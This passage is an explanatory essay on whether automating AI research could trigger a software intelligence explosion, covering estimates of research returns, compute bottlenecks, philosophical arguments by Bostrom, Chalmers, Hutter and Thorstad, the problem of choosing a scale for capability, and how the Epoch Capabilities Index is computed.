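Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the case for strong feedback. They consider a scenario in which AI can do everything that human AI researchers do and the stock of chips stays fixed. A company that doubled its efficiency could run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so research effort would double. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the two responses would multiply to one, and progress would accelerate if the return to research exceeded one.

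In a toy model of this feedback, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling.

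Eth and Davidson define the return as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. The central estimates they cite, from the research group Epoch AI, are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. They argue that these figures leave out improvements made after training and new capabilities, each of which might double the return. Their best guess is that the return is between 1 and 4.

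These adjustments matter a lot, because most central estimates are close to one and none of them measures how efficiently a language model runs. All of the estimates also come from years when researchers' compute was growing. For a world with a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent.

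Progress could be fast for a while even if the return were below one. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, a rate that Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined.

### Scarce compute for experiments

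AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. If σ is above one, enough researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing their experiments better. If σ is below one, a shortage of compute limits total research effort, however many researchers are added. Progress could then accelerate only if φ were above one, in which case it would accelerate even with human researchers alone.

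Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

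Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, an experiment at close to full scale takes more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

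The second estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. The regression also holds training compute fixed, so only the number of employees can vary. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, which would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

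Compute can also weaken the loop without blocking it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the middle case, where σ is one. If compute accounts for about two thirds of the effect of all inputs, adding AI labour alone has only about a third of the effect of increasing all inputs in proportion. This cuts the effective return to research about threefold, to below one.

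Even if limited compute caps the speed of software progress, the cap might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83, so that compute and labour complement each other mildly. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which would fit a year of progress at today's rate into about 12 days.

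Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of compute. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less compute. Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts, or work more on prompts and on the software around the model, which take little compute to test.

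The argument that better algorithms let a company run more experiments works only if the experiments stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm raises the effective compute for experiments and for the largest model in the same proportion. If experiments must grow with the largest model to remain useful, the company can run no more of them than before. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far researchers can trust small experiments.

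### Improvements that need scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust such estimates. To find out which inventions were responsible, the researchers took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the Transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

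The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, the switch to an early form of the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that comes from the new architecture and the better balance, the two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

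The factor of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small change in the LSTM's trend would alter it considerably. The experiments also left out better training data and everything invented after 2023. But the gap widens with scale among the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so that result doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

Estimates of the return to research use the growth rate of efficiency, which can depend on the algorithm chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use the same algorithm, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. Some of the growth attributed to research may therefore come from using more chips. The return to research in a feedback loop with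 a fixed number of chips would then be lower than the historical figure.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. After that, capability stays flat until the company gets more chips. More optimistically, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because growing compute made those the useful ones to look for. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

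In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson writes that a crux of the debate is whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they don't, a company with a fixed supply of chips has trouble finding good ideas as well as using them, because an invention as important as the Transformer could look unimpressive in a small test.

### Work that only people can do

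Research effort also stalls if AI can do most tasks but people still have to do the rest. Many models of the loop ignore this, because they measure research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers.

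Tadepalli's model separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the feedback loop accelerates only if both returns exceed one.

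Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running models at a given level of performance, combined with some estimates from training. By this measure, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, so the return is 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If harder research tasks are simply longer ones, and their lengths are distributed like those of 96 tasks METR uses in its tests, then each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still done by people. This gives a return of 3.45.

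Both figures have wide ranges, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability in 80 percent of the draws, which suggests that the cost of running AI researchers would limit the loop more than the tasks they cannot do would.

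That conclusion assumes that task length is a good predictor of what AI can take over. Choosing a research direction may be hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes, and METR did not choose its tasks to represent AI researchers' work. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49 percent figure assumes that the shortage Whitfill and Wu worry about never arises.

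### Growth spurts

So far, algorithmic efficiency has been a single number, but training a model involves many processes, and AI will probably get better at improving some of them before others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training consists of two necessary processes whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is given by

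1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, for a total of $100 million. AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient and leaves the first unchanged. The run now costs $55 million, so overall efficiency is only about 1.8 times what it was. Even if the second process became free, the run would still cost $50 million, so improving that process alone can at most double overall efficiency.

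At the start, a 1 percent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by about half a percent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement raises efficiency by less than a tenth of a percent, because the second process now makes up only $5 million of the $55 million. The loop therefore weakens as AI improves the second process. Progress accelerates for a time, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

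A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If the code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other parts of training have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Davidson and Houlden assume, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has fully automated AI research. If this is roughly right, the overall limit is far away, though individual parts could reach theirs much sooner.

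Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take expensive training runs to evaluate. AI agents working on easily checked optimisation already tend to find the easy gains quickly and then run out of them. Progress on data may also lag. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to be a gain developers can make only once, though AI may be able to help more with the data and practice tasks used later in training.

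### Time between generations

Improvements also take time to produce a better model, since the largest training runs last for months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. On this view, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

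Burtsev calculates how much a fixed delay slows the loop. In his model, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder gives a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. However much research a company does, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most this factor in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. To go faster, the company would need a shorter cycle or stronger feedback. The number can fall back below one as the remaining improvements get harder, which ends the acceleration.

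### Narrow and broad abilities

The loop depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities do not appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. A model could become much better at speeding up training code while getting only slightly better at running a business.

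Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they keep gaining from better algorithms. Suppose the loop's total is 1.2, so algorithmic progress is accelerating, but each 1 percent rise in efficiency reduces the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this change a superelasticity. Adding it to the loop's total gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 for broad capabilities, so their improvement slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them at other kinds of work.

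The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably reach beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. It might spread further, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

This distinction makes the ECI an awkward measure for the calibration. The threshold of 15 percent per point concerns only what a model adds to AI research, but a new model could gain several points by improving at tasks unrelated to building AI.

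## Stating the argument without a measure of intelligence

A laboratory can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but nobody has a comparable unit for intelligence. Some arguments about self-improvement do not need one, such as the claim that algorithmic efficiency will accelerate. But the claim that capability itself will accelerate requires a particular scale for capability, as does most of the philosophical case for an intelligence explosion.

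### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the growth of machine intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The formula is therefore true by definition, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book for an online reading group. Any prediction has to come from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change.

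In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) works through two cases in which people contribute constant effort and the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels the added effort, and intelligence eventually grows by a steady amount each year. Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

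Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities. This matters because whether recalcitrance falls can depend on the units. Bostrom imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. If capacity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the same effort adds 1, then 2, then 4, so recalcitrance halves each period. But someone could score the same system by its number of doublings, as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each period then adds one unit, and recalcitrance is constant.

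### Chalmers's argument from correlated capacities

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) first gives a version of the argument that assumes a measure of intelligence. Suppose people build an AI more intelligent than themselves by some margin, and every AI can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin. Enough steps then lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence.

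Chalmers then restates the argument in terms of more specific abilities, because many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version has two premises:

1. Some capacity G amplifies itself. People can build systems with more G than they have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
2. Some capacity H that people care about is correlated with G, in the sense that a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H.

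It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something stops people or AI systems from using their abilities. A disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build the next system could do this. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning.

"Proportionate" here means that if one system has 10 percent more G than another, the best system it can build has at least 10 percent more G than the best system the other can build. So if people can build a system with 1.1 times their own G, that system can build one with at least 1.21 times human G, and the *n*th generation has at least 1.1 to the power *n* times human G. A hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. The premise only has to hold within one type of system, for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond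 human level.

But the premise is sensitive to small departures from proportionality. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The generations together would add only about 21 percent. Even if each gain were 95 percent as large as the one before, G would never rise much above seven times its starting level.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers responds that he stipulates a minimum improvement at each step. This resolves the formal objection but leaves open whether real systems would keep improving by at least that much. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and says he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

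He also repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, the superteacher could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but it is unconvincing because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce teachers who are 10 percent better in turn. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion needs some reason to think designing AI is different.

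The restated argument no longer mentions intelligence, but it still needs a scale. To say that one system has 10 percent more programming ability than another, researchers need numbers whose ratios mean something. With only a ranking, they could say that each system can build a better one, but the improvements could shrink to almost nothing. The second premise is less demanding, because people can specify a level of H by naming a task, such as designing a working vaccine, and ask whether every system with enough G can do it.

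### Correlations beyond the observed range

The second premise is about systems with far more G than anyone has yet observed. Suppose four models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test of programming and 9, 17, 23 and 29 on a test of scientific reasoning. The correlation is 0.997, and a straight line through the points predicts that a model with a programming score of 1,000 would score more than 600 for scientific reasoning. But these numbers also fit the formula

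H = 100 × G / (G + 100),

rounded to whole numbers. According to this formula, the model would score 91, and no model would ever reach 100 however well it programmed. Anyone who uses programming as a proxy for scientific reasoning has to know which of these patterns continues, and the four models give almost no indication.

Current models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, but researchers have shown this only within the range they have tested. Chalmers adds that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in artificial systems. He calls this possibility a correlation obstacle and considers its extent an open question. One example would be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work.

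Chalmers offers a weaker premise, in which G has to be correlated only with the ability to build systems that have H, not with H itself. A brilliant but unhappy AI designer might be able to design happy systems, and a model that knew little biology might be able to train another model that knew a great deal. The weaker premise is more plausible, but the first model would still need data about biology, which it could not get by improving its own code.

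### A measure with a maximum

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but thinks it leaves unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He uses a measure that he and the computer scientist Shane Legg had published in 2007, based on a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game. The intelligence of an agent π is

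Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The formula adds up the agent's performance in all environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of K(μ), so simpler environments count more.

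An agent's score always lies between zero and one, because the weights add up to no more than one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems can only approach that score. If the maximum were 1 and each generation halved the remaining distance, the scores might be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on. Every generation would score higher than the last, but the scores would approach 1 rather than grow without limit.

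Hutter distinguishes an "intelligence singularity", where intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise far beyond human level. A measure with a maximum excludes the singularity. Whether it excludes the explosion depends on where humans are on the scale, which nobody knows. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top, but cannot rule it out. He adds that a tiny difference in score might still decide which agents survive or hold power. The weights make this more likely, since an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets 2^100 times less weight, so a system could master many complicated tasks without noticeably raising its score.

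Hutter uses chess to show how much depends on the scale. Perfect play exists in chess, although no computer has enough time to find it by searching every line of play to the end. Suppose perfect play has intelligence I = 1, and compare two ways of scoring a series of programs.

| Program | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 1 / (1 − I) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

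Progress slows on one scale and doubles with every program on the other. If the programs reached perfect play in finite time, the rescaled score would become infinite. Hutter thinks this would be a mathematical singularity but not a real intelligence explosion, because a score of 1 seems a thousand times as good as 0.001, not infinitely better. That is a reasonable intuition about chess, but he has no measurement to support it.

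Benthall looks for limits on a single capacity, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, the hardware limits speed, and a system has no basis for improving its starting assumptions without evidence. Benthall concludes that a system cannot get far by rewriting itself. But a limit on accuracy or speed does little to slow a system that is still far from it, and AI algorithms have recently become hundreds of times more efficient. Benthall's stronger point is that a system has to get data from the world outside it.

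### More speed and more intelligence

Some versions of the explosion argument rely on speed alone. Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that if computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, it will double faster once AI systems do the research. Each doubling would make these AI researchers twice as fast, halving the time to the next doubling, and speed would become infinite within four years.

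Hutter explains why this might not be an explosion of intelligence. If an agent and the simulated world it lives in both run twice as fast, everything happens as before, and the agent cannot tell the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though at some point it will have too little new information to think about. A faster chip also won't improve a program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe. If only the world speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to consider it.

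The boundary is still hard to draw, because many algorithms give better answers when they run for longer. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He would consider it many levels beyond humans even if its thinking were no better than theirs. He suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, then stipulating which improvements count as "intelligence".

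The choice also affects test scores. If a company runs the same model on chips that are twice as fast, the model may score higher on a test with a strict time limit but no higher on one without. A rise in the timed score therefore would not show that the company had built a better model.

### Acceleration and the choice of scale

Suppose four successive models score 100, 110, 120 and 130. Progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 10,000, 12,100, 14,400 and 16,900, which rise by 2,100, then 2,300, then 2,500. The models rank the same, but progress now seems to be accelerating. Taking logarithms instead would make it seem to be slowing down. A graph of scores therefore shows acceleration in capability only if there is a reason to prefer its scale to the alternatives.

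How much a score can show depends on which changes to the numbers would leave its meaning intact.

| Type of scale | Example | Changes that keep the meaning | Claims about progress that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | The new model is better |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | This year's gain was larger than last year's |
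| Ratio | Training compute | Multiplying by a positive number | The percentage growth rate is rising |

Claims about an explosion often mix the last two kinds of growth. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where going from 1 to 2 equals going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it equals going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Relative growth has no fixed meaning on an interval scale because the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 90 from the four scores above gives 10, 20, 30 and 40. The steps are still equal, but the first gain is now 100 percent instead of 10 percent.

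Researchers can try to avoid this by tying the score to something that already has units, such as dollars or hours of human work. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it doesn't settle whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance in ability as going from 100 to 200.

### Where the scale cancels out

Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate that avoids the problem even though it includes capability. One part of the condition multiplies how strongly capability responds to efficiency by how strongly new improvements respond to capability, for example 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

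If we square the capability score, a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the new score by about 1 percent, twice as much as before. But a 1 percent rise in the new score represents only half as much change in the model, so it brings only 0.4 percent more improvements. The product is still 0.4. The two effects cancel in the same way under any smooth rescaling that keeps the order of the models. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they note that the strength of the loop does not depend on this choice.

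Capability is only an intermediate step in this argument, between efficiency and new improvements. Efficiency does have natural units, because it is defined in terms of compute. To measure it, researchers only have to judge when two models perform equally well, not how much better one is than the other. The result still depends on the choice of task, because two models might predict text equally well while one was much better at research.

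The scale no longer cancels out when the claim is that capability accelerates. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so it grows without accelerating, and each tripling adds 7 points to the index.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Index | 100 | 107 | 114 | 121 |
| Growth of the index | | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The index rises by the same number of points each year, so its percentage growth falls. The exponential of the index grows about 1,100-fold every year, so its yearly steps get larger. All three descriptions are correct, but the constant rise in points suggests that capability is growing steadily, the falling percentage growth suggests that it is slowing, and the growth of the exponential suggests that it is accelerating.

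Cunningham and colleagues handle this with the superelasticity, an extra term for how capability's response to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. Their best guess is that the term is close to zero, because the index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. But this holds only because they measure capability as the exponential of the index. If they used the index itself, the term would be about −0.06 at a score of 100, and the loop's total would have to exceed 1.06, rather than 1, for the percentage growth of capability to rise.

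Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to define a unit of capability before testing for an explosion. They compare a model's error on each benchmark task with the lowest possible error, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average across tasks. Capability is zero on a reference date and rises by one unit each time the average falls by one. They then measure *p*, the percentage change in the speed of improvement for each 1 percent rise in capability. If *p* stays above one by a fixed margin, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

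The proposal usefully states its units, but the test does not work as described. Jafari and colleagues say that *p* does not change when the scores are rescaled, yet adding a constant changes it. If capability is 10 and growing exponentially at 10 percent a year, *p* is 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the speed of improvement the same at each moment, but a 1 percent rise in the new score is a 2 percent rise in the old one, so *p* becomes 2. Their measure also has a maximum, because error cannot fall below a minimum, so measured capability can never become infinite, whatever the value of *p*. If the average error starts at eight times the minimum, capability can rise by only about 2.1 units.

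### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI could reach human level, but disputes the growth that would have to follow for an intelligence explosion. Advocates of the explosion typically expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad argues that a claim this large needs much stronger evidence than they have given. Accelerating trends often end. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now project that it will level off at around 11 billion.

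Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at the rate of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

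Chalmers could reply that progress can accelerate even as problems get harder, if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The figures for chips support this. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while 43 years of Moore's law produced more than 21 doublings of chip capacity. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, which in Cunningham and colleagues' terms is a return to research of about five. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled research effort, progress would have sped up despite the harder problems. Effort did not grow that fast, so the calculation shows only that harder ideas are not a decisive objection. Thorstad could still object that processes AI cannot speed up, such as building factories, would hold back the rest.

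Another objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

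This evidence depends on the choice of units as much as the claims Thorstad criticises do. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gained 400 points every decade would improve linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating the original version would grow exponentially, from about 10 to 1 after one decade to 100 to 1 after two and 1,000 to 1 after three. Thorstad can fairly answer that people who predict exponential growth in intelligence should say which scale they mean. Still, linear progress in Elo is no better evidence against an intelligence explosion than exponential progress in odds would be for one.

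Thorstad's most damaging criticism is of the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that the pattern would last through many generations of AI. Turing may not have been more intelligent than all of his contemporaries who designed no computers, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small.

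Chalmers can accept the point about intelligence, since his restated argument needs only a capacity for design. But premise 1 requires a designer to build better designers, and Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything. Programs that edit their own code have some ability to design, and experiments that compare them with frozen versions provide much better evidence than Turing's machines do. But in the longest controlled comparison, the gains shrank even where the improver got better, which is incompatible with Chalmers's argument.

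## How capability scores are built

AI capability has no unit of its own, and the two measures that researchers use most to track progress address this in different ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into an abstract scale. METR's time horizon uses the time people need to complete the same tasks. Both use an idea from educational testing called item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Statisticians can't observe ability or difficulty directly, but they can estimate both if enough people answer overlapping sets of questions.

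### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stay useful for no more than a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. To measure progress from the first pair to the second, researchers have to put many benchmarks on a common scale.

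The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

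The formula uses only the difference between capability C and difficulty D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has to be set by fixing two numbers by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

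Suppose two models, fixed at 130 and 150 in the same way, have each taken two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (130) | 50% | 12% |
| Newer model (150) | 88% | 88% |

Four scores are just enough to find the two difficulties and the two slopes. Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which is about −2 for a score of 12 percent, 0 for 50 percent and 2 for 88 percent. On benchmark A, 20 points of capability raise this quantity from 0 to 2, so the slope is 0.1. The older model scored 50 percent, so A's difficulty equals that model's capability, 130. On benchmark B, the same 20 points raise the quantity from −2 to 2, so the slope is 0.2. The quantity reaches 0 halfway between the two models' capabilities, so B's difficulty is 140. B is therefore the harder benchmark, even though the newer model got the same score on both.

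Suppose a developer tests a third model only on B, and it scores 95 percent. The logarithm of the odds is about 2.9, and dividing by the slope of 0.2 puts the model about 15 points above B's difficulty, at 155. The formula also predicts that the model would score about 92 percent on A. In the same way, a model from 2019 and one from 2026 can be on the same scale without sharing a test, as long as the models released between them link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

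With real data there are far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and chose the values that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to place the benchmarks on a common scale. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian version of the same model. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90 percent interval. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are set by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position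 relative to them.

Scores in the middle range are required because benchmarks saturate. In the example, a model at 170 would score 99.8 percent on B and a model at 180 would score 99.97 percent. A 10-point gain in capability would change the result by about one question in 500, which a few wrongly marked answers could hide. Measuring the most capable models therefore depends on a supply of new, hard benchmarks. But few models have done well on these yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult such benchmarks are. Because all the values are calculated together, a model's score can also change when other models take a new test.

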